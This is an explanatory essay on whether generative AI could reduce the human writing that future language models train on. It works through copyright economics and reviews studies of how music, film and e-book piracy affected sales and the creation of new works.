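# Will generative AI erode incentives to produce the human text future models learn from?

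## What is being forecast and what it depends on

Language models are generative AI programs that produce text. They learn from very large collections of writing, most of which people wrote for other people to read. The models' output then competes with that writing. Someone who gets a satisfactory answer from a chatbot may never visit the news report, forum thread or encyclopedia entry that the answer draws on. If writers lose readers and income this way, they may write less, and developers would then have less new text for training future models.

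Researchers had this worry before chatbots, when they noticed a "paradox of reuse" in search engines, which displayed facts from Wikipedia on the results page so that readers didn't need to visit the site. In an early essay on ChatGPT, *the paradox of reuse language models edition*, Nicholas Vincent predicted a more extreme form of the paradox, since users would see fewer links and the answers would draw on many more sites than Wikipedia. The economists Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that people have much less reason to invest in good work if AI firms can take it freely and turn it into something that largely replaces it.

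The forecast concerns human-written text, meaning text whose wording a person composed without a generative model. The web now also contains assisted text, which a person produces with a model drafting or rewriting part of it, and generated text, which a model composes with little or no human rewriting.

### One article, followed through

Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper spends two days finding out why the local water company raised its charges, and the article costs $600 to produce and earns three cents in advertising per reader. With 25,000 readers it brings in $750, so the editor commissions another like it.

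Now 20,000 people ask a language model the same question and get a decent answer. Of these, 8,000 would otherwise have opened the article. Readership drops to 17,000, income drops to $510, and the article loses $90. The editor cancels the follow-up, so nobody investigates when the company raises its charges again a year later, and the next model has only the company's press release to train on.

Michael Smith and Rahul Telang describe the same mechanism for subscriptions in Lutes (2025), *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a collection by ten economists convened by the U.S. Copyright Office. A newspaper subscriber who can ask a model to summarise the day's stories and expand on the interesting ones has less reason to keep paying. The newspaper may also lose licence fees if the model draws users away from news aggregators that pay for the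 paper's articles.

Small changes in the numbers would reverse the outcome. The displacement rate is the number of sales lost for each unauthorised copy or free substitute that people consume. Here it is 0.4, or 8,000 lost readings divided by 20,000 model answers. The article breaks even at 20,000 readers, so it would have made money at any rate below 0.25. If the reporter had used a model to transcribe the interviews and cut the cost to $480, the article would have made a profit even with 17,000 readers. A $90 payment from the model's developer would also have covered the loss. A retired engineer who wrote about water charges for pleasure might not have noticed the missing income.

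### The five premises

Written out, the forecast needs five things to be true.

1. Generated text displaces human-written text: people who would have read or bought a person's work use a model's output instead.
2. Lost income or attention reduces the amount of new human writing.
3. Cheaper production does not make up for the reduction.
4. Future models need the writing that goes missing.
5. No payment scheme arises in time to restore the incentive.

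Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 together are enough to predict that people will write less. This is a problem for AI only if premise 4 is also true. If premise 4 is false, writers and their readers could lose a great deal while the models keep improving.

Each premise is a matter of degree, including displacement. At one extreme, a model reproduces a work nearly word for word, and the effect resembles piracy. But Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, also in Lutes's collection, point out that generated work can substitute for human work without resembling any particular piece, as when a singer who would have commissioned a song from a songwriter settles for a generated one. On the other hand, some people who use a model would never have paid for the human version, so their use displaces no sales. Economists have spent two decades measuring how much digital piracy replaces sales, which makes piracy the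 best available test case.

How far lost income reduces writing depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage change in new works when creators' expected income changes by one per cent. If income across a whole trade fell by 32 per cent, as it did for the water article, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean about 16 per cent fewer new works, and an elasticity of 0.1 about 3 per cent fewer. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews a formal model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues whose outcome also depends on how much people cut back. A physician who works through a hard diagnosis learns about the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. AI can provide the diagnosis without adding to that knowledge. General knowledge and the AI's advice then both decay, but only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

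Generative AI also makes text cheaper to produce, which strengthens the incentive to produce it. Reimers and Waldfogel compare it to digitisation, which reduced both creators' revenue and their costs, and warn that looking at either effect alone is misleading. Higher output may still not make up for a loss of human writing. If a reporter writes twice as many articles with a model drafting half of each, the volume of text goes up, but the volume of human-written text may not.

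*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, and corrected for the errors of AI-detection software. It estimates that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate does not separate generated text from edited text, or show whether the new pages replaced human writing or added to it.

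Premise 4 is based on the observation that language models have so far improved by training on more and better human writing, which Reimers and Waldfogel call the models' fuel. Training on generated text instead risks model collapse, in which successive models lose diversity and accuracy.

A legal right to payment may not be enough. Dai and colleagues show in a theoretical model that a dominant AI firm buying from many scattered sellers would pay too little to elicit the best work, and would underpay the most original writers most, even if writers held firm rights and could bargain at no cost. Payment can also increase the displacement of creators by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a platform that sells creators' work alongside output from an AI system trained on that work. When the platform pays nothing for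 training data, it has to price creators' work so that even the weaker seller keeps enough customers to stay, because a creator who leaves takes her data with her. When it has to share its AI revenue, it can raise the price of creators' work until the weaker seller's sales fall to zero, and she still stays on as a supplier of data. The result comes from two creators deciding whether to stay on a platform, so it doesn't show how much new work a paid supplier would go on making.

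### Costly to write, cheap to copy

Income matters to writing because the newspaper pays for the reporter's two days before anyone reads the article, and it is hard to keep people away from the wording once it is public. The two days are a fixed cost, while another copy costs almost nothing. One person's reading also leaves just as much for the next. Economists call goods with these properties non-rival and non-excludable.

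Without legal protection, anyone could republish the article without paying for the reporting. Competition among copiers would push the price down to the cost of making a copy, which is effectively zero online, so the newspaper would never recover its $600. Some works would therefore never appear, even though readers would value them at more than they cost to make.

Copyright gives creators an exclusive right to reproduce and sell their work for a period, so the owner can charge more than the cost of a copy and recover the fixed cost of creating the work. But someone who would pay one dollar for an ebook priced at ten goes without, even though serving that reader would cost nothing. The right also raises costs for later writers who build on existing work. Because copyright trades access to existing works against the incentive to create new ones, legislators and courts limit it by letting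 it expire and through doctrines such as fair use, the United States rule that permits some unlicensed uses, judged case by case.

Copyright can encourage new work, but it can also raise prices. Peukert (2025), *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, collects historical examples of both effects. When French law under Napoleon brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there produced more and better operas. But when Britain extended existing copyright in 1814 and the United States did so in 1998, prices rose and little or no additional work resulted.

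A language model disrupts this arrangement because copyright protects wording. A model that explains the water charges in its own words may copy nobody, so the newspaper's exclusive right does not stop it from competing. The legal dispute has therefore shifted to whether developers need permission to train on the article. The old trade-off applies again, with developers in the place of the later writers who want access. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use improves welfare when training data are abundant but becomes counterproductive when new human-created data are scarce.

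### Stock and flow

Whether training data are abundant or scarce depends on whether one means the stock or the flow. The stock is all the existing text that could be used for training, and the flow is the new text people add in a given period. Peukert builds his analysis on this distinction because payment can increase the flow but cannot change the stock. A royalty to the estate of a novelist who died in 1960 may be fair, but it cannot give developers more text to train on, whereas the royalty a living novelist expects on her next book can encourage her to write it.

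Peukert allows that payment for existing text can also support new writing. Many publishers finance new work from the earnings of old work, so a newspaper paid for its archive may spend some of the money on reporters. This depends on the owner choosing to reinvest, however, and a firm that has stopped commissioning new writing could collect the same sum.

The stock is very large. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The monthly figure overstates the flow, since each crawl also captures pages that have been online for years. Beside such a stock a few cancelled articles look trivial, and they would be if old text kept its value for ever. Peukert assumes that it does not. Some fraction of the stock's value, written λ, goes stale each period, and the model measures freshness as

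μ = flow ÷ (λ × stock), with a maximum of 1.

A stock of 1,000 units that loses 5 per cent of its value a year needs 50 new units a year to stay level. If writers supply only 40, μ is 0.8. The value of the AI system is then multiplied by μ raised to the power m, which measures how much users care about up-to-date material. If m is 0.5, the system loses about 11 per cent of its value; if m is zero, it loses nothing. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that neither λ nor m is close to zero.

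### Training and retrieval

Developers use text in two ways, and a drop in new human writing would affect each differently. The first is training, which means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, on a body of text. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*. The parameters start as random numbers. Given the words "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word Jane Austen wrote, "people", and adjusts the parameters slightly to make "people" more likely. It repeats this for each word in the passage and then across millions or billions of documents.

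After training, the model uses only its parameters, not the text itself. Some passages can still be recovered from it. One study that the Copyright Office discusses found that a model had memorised at least one per cent of its training data.

Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. In the Copyright Office's example, someone asks which show won the 2024 Emmy for outstanding drama. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes a search query and sends it to a search engine. The system pulls the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and Billboard, and Claude uses that text to write its answer.

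A single article hardly matters to training, where it is one document among billions, and any harm from having fewer new articles would appear only when developers train a later model. Retrieval, however, may depend entirely on one article, because if no reporter covers the water charges, a model has nothing to fetch that afternoon. Retrieval also makes a model a closer rival to the newspaper, since it can answer questions about today's events, but it can also bring the newspaper credit and payment. Vincent recalls in a later essay, *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, that the first chatbots offered no links and so could not credit their sources; web search made credit possible again. Someone can also count and charge for each page fetched, whereas developers maintain that they cannot trace how much any one work contributed to a trained model.

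### Who writes the text, and what they get for it

Newspapers produce only part of the human text that models learn from. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to sort a cleaned sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9 per cent of the text, product pages 11.5 per cent, news articles 9.0 per cent, academic writing 2.7 per cent and creative writing 1.9 per cent. Web shares understate how much training text comes from books, which developers often collect separately. The Copyright Office describes a 2022 Google training set in which books were about one in 500 documents but a fifth of the text.

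These writers work for quite different rewards, so a model that answers in their place takes different things from them.

| Who writes | What they get for it | What a substitute can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Wages, which subscriptions, advertising and licence fees pay for | Visits and subscriptions |
| Authors of books | Advances, royalties, recognition | Sales |
| Companies | Customers for something other than the text | Little, if buyers still find the product |
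| Academics | Salary, promotion, citations; seldom royalties | Readers, and perhaps credit |
| Forum users | Help in return, standing among their peers | Questions to answer and people to answer them for |
| Encyclopedia editors | Satisfaction in the work and in its public use | Visitors, some of whom would have become editors or donors |
| Bloggers | An audience, sometimes advertising income | The audience |

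Money is the main return for only a few of these groups, which weakens premise 2 in its simplest form but does not refute it. Smith and Telang argue that non-financial motives respond to rewards much as financial ones do. Some people publish for recognition, which they lose when an AI answer omits their name. Others care about how people use their words, and they lose control of that once the words enter a training set. Volunteer sites also have bills to pay, and Vincent notes that visits to Wikipedia bring in its donations.

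Human-written text can decline on company websites even if no one loses readers or money, a problem the five premises do not cover. A dog-walking service, for example, will keep its website whatever happens to publishing, but it may let a model write the pages. Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated or AI-edited text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least-connected part of the web, where small businesses, local groups and personal sites predominate, compared with 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites.

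The groups also differ in how useful their writing is to a model. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of text to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects. The predicted best mixture contained far more academic writing and question-and-answer forum text than the web does, and people mostly write both without royalties.

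## How much piracy reduced sales

Suppose 100 people each download an unauthorised copy of an album that sells for $10. At a displacement rate of 0.2, 20 of them would otherwise have bought it, so the seller loses $200. The other 80 gain an album they would not have bought, without reducing the seller's revenue. At a rate of one, all 100 would otherwise have bought the album, so the seller would lose $1,000 and nobody would gain music they would have gone without.

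The harm piracy does to a seller depends on how many people copy as well as on the rate at which copies replace sales. At a rate of 0.2, if 100 people download an album that still sells 1,000 copies, the seller loses 20 sales, or about 2 per cent of what the album could have sold. If 10,000 people download it, the seller loses 2,000 sales, or two thirds. Published estimates sometimes give the rate and sometimes the total loss, and the two are easy to confuse.

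### Popular works attract both buyers and copiers

Nobody can observe the sales that piracy prevented, and the obvious comparisons are misleading. In *Piracy Landscape Study*, a review of research for the US patent office, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2020) note that worldwide sales of recorded music fell by more than half in the ten years after Napster made file sharing popular. But a recession or new kinds of entertainment could have caused part of that fall. Comparisons between works or between customers, by contrast, make piracy look helpful, because the films that people pirate most also tend to sell best, and people who pirate are more likely to buy than people who don't.

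*Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, an earlier review by the same economists (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2014), gives an example of the mistake. Dutch researchers questioned 1,500 people, found that pirates bought as many CDs as everyone else, and concluded that downloading need not threaten sales. But pirates may be keener on music, and without piracy they might have bought more than everyone else. Alejandro Zentner used similar data on 15,000 Europeans but allowed for differences in their taste for music, and found that file sharing cut the probability of buying music by 30 per cent.

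Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, explain the same problem with two record shops, HMV and Sam Goody. Hardly anyone buys an album twice, so a copy sold at HMV is a sale lost to Sam Goody. Yet the two shops' weekly sales of an album rise and fall together, because both depend on how popular the album is that week. Someone with only the weekly figures might conclude that sales at one shop increase sales at the other.

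Researchers get around this by finding something that changes how much people copy without changing how much they want the work. Economists call it an instrument, or a natural experiment if it is a single event. For example, one university may give its students fast internet connections while another does not. A government may pass an anti-piracy law that its neighbours lack, or close a pirate site that some countries used more than others. If sales then change where piracy changed and not elsewhere, piracy is the likely reason. These methods can still mislead, because fast internet also brings other entertainment that competes with music, and two countries may differ in more than their laws.

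### Two early studies of music

The best-known finding that piracy did little harm comes from Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*. They obtained logs of 1.75 million downloads from two file-sharing servers over 17 weeks in late 2002, and matched the American downloads to weekly US sales of 680 albums. Their main instrument was German school holidays. German users supplied about one in six of the files Americans downloaded, and German teenagers shared more when they were off school, which made files quicker and easier for Americans to get. The holidays presumably had no other effect on what Americans bought.

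Albums did not sell measurably worse in weeks when they were easier to download. Depending on the version of the model, ending file sharing would have raised 2002 sales by 6.5 million albums or lowered them by 8.9 million. The industry sold 803 million CDs that year. Even the least precise version ruled out a loss from file sharing of more than 24.1 million albums, or 3 per cent of sales.

In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, the economist Stan Liebowitz criticized the use of German school holidays as an instrument for American file sharing. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that American file sharing would stop altogether if every German secondary pupil were in school. Danaher and colleagues report that, by Liebowitz's count, every pupil was in school in 7 of the 17 weeks. Liebowitz also argued that the holidays were related to American sales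 through the Christmas season, which would violate the assumption that they affected sales only through piracy.

Rob and Waldfogel raised a different objection, that comparing downloads and sales in the same week misses later lost sales. A student who copies an album in September may decline to buy it in December because the file lasts. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tested for delays of up to six weeks and found no effect, which does not rule out an effect after a longer delay. Nine years later, in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) accepted that piracy had helped reduce music sales but still denied that it was the main cause.

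Rob and Waldfogel (2006) asked 412 students at four American universities which albums they had bought and downloaded. Each recent download was associated with about 0.2 fewer purchases. The average student had downloaded 1.24 albums in the past year and bought 2.61. The model predicts that the average student would have bought 2.86 without downloading, so downloading had reduced purchases by about 9 per cent.

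The estimate of 0.2 lost purchases per download is probably too low, because music lovers both download and buy more. When Rob and Waldfogel used students' university or broadband access as an instrument for downloading, their estimates for recent albums rose to between 0.9 and 1.5. A rate above one is hard to believe, because each download would have to prevent more than one purchase. The higher estimates are also much less precise, so they suggest that the true rate is above 0.2 but don't show by how much.

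The students valued downloaded albums at a third to a half less than the ones they bought, which helps explain why most downloads did not replace a purchase. In a second survey, Rob and Waldfogel asked 92 students what each hit album was worth to them before and after they listened to it. Downloading cut spending on these albums from $126 to $100 per student but raised the benefit to each student by $70. The students gained more than the record companies lost, but this calculation leaves out any effect on the making of new albums.

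### From 3.5 to 64 per cent

Peukert collects studies that estimate piracy reduced sales of music, films and software by between 3.5 and 64 per cent, along with others that found negligible losses or even gains. The figures at both ends of that range measure the overall fall in sales, not the displacement rate.

The 3.5 per cent comes from *Piracy on the Silver Screen* (Rob and Waldfogel, 2006), a survey of about 500 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students went through a list of 150 popular films and marked how they had seen each one. On average they reported 54.2 paid viewings and 3.0 unpaid ones. An unpaid first viewing displaced about one paid viewing, and an unpaid repeat viewing about 0.2. That comes to roughly two lost viewings per student, or 3.5 per cent. This loss is the smallest in Peukert's range, despite one of the highest displacement rates, because these students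 seldom pirated films.

At the other end, *The effects of movie piracy on box-office revenue* (Yue, 2020) estimated that piracy cost Chinese cinemas 64 per cent of their revenue on average. Yue used the availability of pirated films and the intensity of downloading as proxies for pirated viewings, which could not all be counted. A survey of Chinese university students by Bai and Waldfogel found only 0.14 lost sales per illegal download. Both figures could hold in one market only if viewers watched about thirteen pirated films for every one they paid for. That may have been true of some films and years, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

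American cinemas seem to have lost far less. Western News (2018), the news service of Western University in Canada, reported on a study by Liu that compared BitTorrent downloads with film sales over 40 weeks of 2015. Liu estimated the loss at $231 million, or about 2.7 per cent of box-office revenue.

### Twenty-nine studies out of 33

In a review for the patent office, Danaher and colleagues counted 33 peer-reviewed studies of whether digital piracy reduces legal sales. Of these, 29 reported significant harm.

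| Market | Studies | Found harm | What the others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | 20 | 17 | Two found no effect; one found a small gain in some countries and no effect in others |
| Cinema | 6 | 5, one of them a small loss and one only for big releases | No effect |
| Home video, television and streaming | 8 | 7 | No effect on DVD sales after a television broadcast |
| E-books | 1 | 1 | |

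The rows add up to 35 because two of the film studies covered both cinemas and home viewing. Smith and Telang themselves wrote the study of DVD sales, which looked at films long after their sales had peaked.

The count is good evidence of the direction of the effect but weak evidence of its size, and estimates of the size disagree even for the same event. Liebowitz attributed almost the whole fall in record sales from 1998 to 2003 to piracy, while Seung-Hyun Hong attributed about a fifth of the fall after Napster to it. The loss also depends on timing. Another study found that when a film leaked before it reached cinemas, its box-office revenue fell by 19.1 per cent on top of any loss from later piracy. None of the music studies has data from after 2012, when subscription streaming began to replace buying albums and songs.

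Counting only peer-reviewed work leaves out *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015), a large survey on music, films, games and books carried out for the European Commission. According to CopyBuzz's *EC Diagnosed with © 'Ostrich Syndrome'*, the researchers questioned almost 30,000 people in six countries in autumn 2014. PC Gamer reported the result under the headline *EU Commission report doesn't find a link between piracy and sales*. That finding counts against the largest estimates of lost sales, though it doesn't show that the loss was zero.

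### Free copies as advertising

Some free copies create sales. A person may try an album and then buy it, or watch a film and recommend it to friends who then pay to see it. Economists call this the discovery effect. It should be strongest for obscure works, because most people already know about blockbusters.

To test how piracy affected sales, Peukert and two co-authors compared box-office takings before and after the 2012 closure of Megaupload, a very popular site where people stored and shared files, many of them pirated. According to a summary by Danaher and colleagues, the biggest releases, about a tenth of the films, earned more after the site closed. The middle 80 per cent showed no significant change. Some small independent films earned less, which suggests that pirates had been bringing them an audience.

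For books, the best test comes from Google's project to scan library collections and put them online. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) found that scanning a book significantly raised demand for its physical copies, by up to 8 per cent. The gain was greater for less popular books and spread to other works by the same authors that Google had not scanned. An earlier draft reported larger effects, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. In that draft, people bought little-known scanned books at a 40 per cent higher rate than unscanned ones, while sales of popular books fell by about 10 per cent.

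Nagaraj and Reimers found that scanning also let independent publishers bring out new editions of existing titles, which added to sales. Part of the gain therefore went to publishers that had nothing to do with the original book, so higher sales of a work do not always mean more income for its writer or first publisher.

### Pirated e-books

Researchers have studied book piracy much less than music or film piracy. The patent office review found only one peer-reviewed study, Reimers's *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016). Some publishers hire specialist firms to find pirated copies of particular titles and send websites notices demanding their removal. Reimers compared changes in sales between titles that gained this protection and titles that did not. Protection raised e-book sales by more than 14 per cent, mostly by stopping casual copying rather than professional piracy.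 Since takedown notices never remove every copy, the full loss to piracy was probably larger. Protection did not raise print sales, which suggests that people who download a pirated e-book would otherwise have bought the e-book rather than the paperback.

*Internet piracy and book sales* describes a later experiment with publishers in Poland. The researchers paired books with similar prices, formats and past sales, and an anti-piracy firm protected one book from each pair for a year. The firm found pirated copies on 53 sites and repeatedly sent notices, getting enough copies removed to reduce piracy substantially. Sales of the protected books rose a little.

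The rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Good e-Reader quotes the researchers as also reporting a gain of about 9 per cent from a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with a starting estimate. Their starting estimate came from earlier piracy studies, so the 9 per cent partly repeats those studies' findings and is not independent support for them.

The e-book results fit a pattern in film. Danaher and Smith found that closing Megaupload raised revenue from film downloads and digital rentals by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent across 12 countries, whereas Peukert and his co-authors found no change at the box office for most films. *Internet piracy and book sales* suggests that a pirated file is a better substitute for a paid download than for a trip to the cinema. Piracy displaces more sales when the free version closely resembles what the seller offers, so a single displacement rate for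 books or films would hide most of the variation.

### Enforcement or better services

Both sides in the argument over remedies accept that piracy has cost some sellers money, but they disagree about what reversed the losses. Danaher, Smith and Telang hold that enforcement can do so. After France passed a law that penalised repeat file sharers, digital music sales rose by 20 to 25 per cent relative to similar countries. Sales in Sweden rose by 36 per cent after a major anti-piracy law. They think legal services also help, but only to a limited extent. When the broadcaster NBC took its programmes off iTunes in 2007, piracy of them rose by 12 per cent relative to other networks' programmes, and it fell when they returned. Their review found no case in which making legal versions more available or more appealing had cut piracy by more than 25 per cent.

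Peukert cites the same French and Swedish studies but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the gains typically vanished within six months. Courts closed or blocked some services, but pirates soon found alternatives, and lawsuits against individuals did not stop the rest. Peukert argues that the turning point came when licensed services arrived that people preferred to piracy. iTunes sold single songs cheaply, and later Spotify and Netflix offered large catalogues for a subscription. Unlicensed music consumption has fallen continuously since 2010, while piracy of films and television has declined more slowly.

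A large gain can also be brief, so the French and Swedish figures do not settle whether enforcement can keep working. The best evidence on that comes from Britain, where the courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in three rounds. The first round blocked one prominent site, and its users mainly moved to other pirate sites. The two later rounds, which blocked 14 and then 52 sites, raised legal viewing by about 7 to 12 per cent. Occasional action against single targets therefore seems to fail much as Peukert describes. Blocking many sites at once can bring people back to paid services, though it is less certain how long they stay.

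The fall in music piracy since 2010 is weak evidence that licensed services reduce piracy, because other things also changed in those years, as they did after Napster. Even if piracy falls, sellers may not earn what they used to. Danaher and colleagues argue that piracy weakens creators' position when they negotiate with a platform, because people can still get a work that its creator refuses to license. They note that Apple Music pays about $12 per thousand streams and Spotify about $7.50, while YouTube, which hosts both licensed and unlicensed music, pays $1.50. They describe these figures as only loosely consistent with their argument.

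YouTube, however, found a way to pay copyright owners for copying it could not prevent. Its Content ID system detects uploads that contain a registered work and lets the owner block them or collect the advertising income. Peukert reports that by 2021 owners had chosen the income in more than 90 per cent of hundreds of millions of claims.

Enforcement and licensed services also depend on each other. The French law could raise digital sales only because people who stopped pirating had licensed shops to buy from.

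## Whether piracy reduced the making of new works

Lost sales reduce the supply of new work only if they change what people decide to make. Economists describe that decision with an entry rule, under which a creator or company makes a work if its expected income at least covers its cost. The rule uses expected income because a publisher or film studio has to spend the money before it knows how well the work will sell.

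Suppose creators are considering 1,000 possible works. Their expected incomes run evenly from $0 to $100,000, and each would cost $50,000 to make. Creators make the 500 works that can expect $50,000 or more. Piracy then cuts every expected income by 30 per cent, so only the 286 works that could expect at least $71,429 without piracy still cover their cost. If new technology then halves the cost of making a work to $25,000, 643 works cover their cost.

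| Situation | Highest expected income | Cost of a work | Works made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No piracy | $100,000 | $50,000 | 500 |
| Piracy | $70,000 | $50,000 | 286 |
| Piracy and cheaper production | $70,000 | $25,000 | 643 |
| Cheaper production without piracy | $100,000 | $25,000 | 750 |

The number of works rose from 500 to 643, but cheaper production alone would have raised it to 750, so piracy prevented 107 works. Someone who compared only the starting and final counts could miss this loss.

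In the example, a 30 per cent loss of income from piracy alone leads creators to make 43 per cent fewer works, a supply elasticity of about 1.4. If costs fall at the same time, output rises by 29 per cent while income falls by 30 per cent. The elasticity is then about minus 1, which would mean that creators make more when they earn less. The 1.4 depends entirely on the example's even spread of incomes. If most candidate works were expected to earn far more than they cost, or if their creators enjoyed the work enough to make them at a loss, the same fall in income would cancel very few.

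*Digital Piracy, Film Quality, and Social Welfare* (Danaher and Smith, 2017) applies the entry rule to *The Hurt Locker*, which won the Academy Award for best picture. The film sold about six million cinema tickets and was illegally downloaded about ten million times. If one in five of those downloads replaced a ticket, it would have sold eight million without piracy. Investors would therefore refuse a similar film that needed seven million sales to cover its budget, though they would have backed it without piracy. Nobody can identify the films that investors refused for this reason, so researchers have to look for a shortfall in the total number of films made.

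### The quality of music after Napster

File sharing reached recorded music first, and revenue fell steeply, so any shortage of new work should have appeared there first. Counting albums is a poor test, since thousands of amateur recordings could hide the loss of a few hundred good ones. Joel Waldfogel therefore tried to measure the quality of each year's new music. *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the three indices he built.

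The critics' index uses retrospective lists, such as a magazine's choice of the best albums of a decade. Waldfogel statistically combined 88 of these lists from the United States, England, Canada and Ireland, covering more than 16,000 works released between 1960 and 2007. A year scores well if critics later chose many works from it. The index rises during the 1960s, falls through the 1980s, recovers in the mid-1990s, falls again late in that decade and is flat after 2000.

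The airplay index uses what radio stations played between 2004 and 2008. Stations play songs less as they age, so Waldfogel estimated the usual decline and attributed the remaining difference to the year of release. Suppose stations usually play eight-year-old songs half as often as four-year-old ones. If in 2006 they played songs from 1998 two thirds as often as songs from 2002, then 1998 counts as the better year for music. The sales index applies the same method to the industry's Gold and Platinum awards, which go to records that sell more than 500,000 and one million copies. Both indices rise during the 1960s and fall into the 1980s. After 1999, when Napster appeared, both rise sharply.

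None of the three indices shows a decline after Napster. The critics' index stopped falling, and the two based on sales and airplay improved. As the digest acknowledges, the indices cannot show whether music would have improved even more without piracy.

In *Piracy Undermining Content Creation*, a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, Waldfogel attributes the result to lower costs. He says digital technology made it easier to listen without paying but also cheaper to bring new work to market, and that the second effect was larger. Independent labels, which benefit most when recording and distribution become cheap, accounted for a growing share of successful albums.

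### More albums, books and films

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2010) argue in *File Sharing and Copyright* that piracy left creators' incentives largely intact. They give the supporting counts in a 2009 conference version. American releases of new albums rose from 35,516 in 2000 to 79,695 in 2007, an increase of more than 50 per cent even without the 25,159 albums released only in digital form. The number of new books rose by 66 per cent between 2002 and 2007. World production of feature films rose from 3,807 in 2003 to 4,989 in 2007. It grew even in countries where film piracy was rampant, from 140 to 402 in China and from 80 to 124 in South Korea.

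Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf argue that piracy might not discourage creators, partly because it reduces sales only modestly and partly because free copies can raise demand for something else the creator sells. Before Napster, an artist had to sell 8.47 CDs to bring in $20 of concert revenue, but only 6.36 between 1999 and 2002. Concert prices rose, and artists toured more. They found that combined American spending on CDs and concerts grew by 5 per cent between 1997 and 2007, while music sales alone fell by 15 per cent.

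The other reason is that money may have little to do with the decision to make music. In a survey of 2,755 musicians and songwriters, more than three quarters had a paying job outside music, and two thirds earned less than a fifth of their income from music. Many enjoy the work. Others may be hoping for a rare hit, since the top 1 per cent of new releases took 82 per cent of new-release sales in 2007. A musician who hopes to earn $3 million from a hit would probably still try if it paid $2 million. This argument fits musicians better than the companies that finance them. A label that backs a hundred artists in the hope of one star would lose $1 million if that star's hit earned $2 million instead of $3 million, and it may respond by backing fewer artists.

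The counts alone are not enough to separate these explanations from falling costs, and Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accept that cheaper digital production accounts for part of the increase. Output can also rise while piracy prevents some works, as in the third row of the table above, where it prevents 107. The counts also give an amateur's first album the same weight as a major one, and only 950 of the new albums of 2007 sold more than 25,000 copies.

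### Why more attempts bring more hits

Whether the other 78,000 albums matter depends on how well anyone can predict success. If record companies could tell which albums people would like, they would already have been releasing the good ones, and cheaper production would add only albums they had rightly turned down. Economists call the many works that each sell a little the long tail. Listeners with unusual tastes would gain from it, but the most popular music would be the same as before.

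Companies are bad at predicting which works will succeed, however, so some of the extra releases become hits. In the worked example, suppose that one in 20 of the 286 works with the highest expected incomes becomes a hit, and one in 50 of the rest. The 286 include about 14 hits. When cheaper production raises the total to 643, the 357 added works include about 7 more, even though each was expected to earn less than any of the first 286.

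The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) used a model of demand for music to estimate how much it matters that a work's success is hard to predict. They compared the gain to listeners if the added works are the ones that seemed least promising in advance with the gain if they are the ones that proved least popular afterwards. An earlier version of the study estimated that the first gain was more than 15 times the second. The 2016 paper gives a more cautious estimate of perhaps more than ten times.

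Digital sales data from the United States, Canada and 15 European countries support the mechanism. In *Even the losers get lucky sometimes* (2016), the same two economists found that records from new artists and independent labels, which had modest prospects at release, made up a growing share of the top sellers.

Unpredictability also makes any drop in the number of attempts more harmful, because some of the cancelled works would have been hits. The public would hardly notice if piracy cancelled only works that would have failed anyway. In the example, piracy without cheaper production cancels 214 works, and at one hit in 50, about four of them would have been hits.

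### Indian film from 1985 to 2000

To isolate the effect of lost income, researchers need a case in which piracy spread but production did not become cheaper. Telang and Waldfogel (2018), in *Piracy and new product creation*, studied such a case in the Indian film industry. Video recorders spread through India in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade the country had about 60,000 video parlours and 30,000 cassette libraries, nearly all of them showing or renting pirated films. In the 1990s some 30,000 neighbourhood cable operators took over. Most of them showed two or three films a day without permission, often while the same films were still in nearby cinemas. Neither video recorders nor cable made filming cheaper. In August 1997 Bollywood's producers stopped all film work for a day in protest. Around 2000, multiplex cinemas, foreign sales, television licences and tougher enforcement brought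 producers new money.

Nobody recorded how many pirated films Indians watched, so in a 2014 working paper Telang and Waldfogel looked for piracy's effect on film revenue. They had box-office revenue for 1,842 Hindi releases, covering the top 20 films of each year from 1960 to 2010 and the top 50 from 1981. They used viewers' ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) to compare films of similar appeal. For a given rating, revenue in the piracy years was about 40 per cent below its long-run trend (a difference of 0.50 in logarithms). The gap was about 31 per cent (0.38 in logarithms) when they included the lower-ranked films and allowed for each film's place in its year's ranking.

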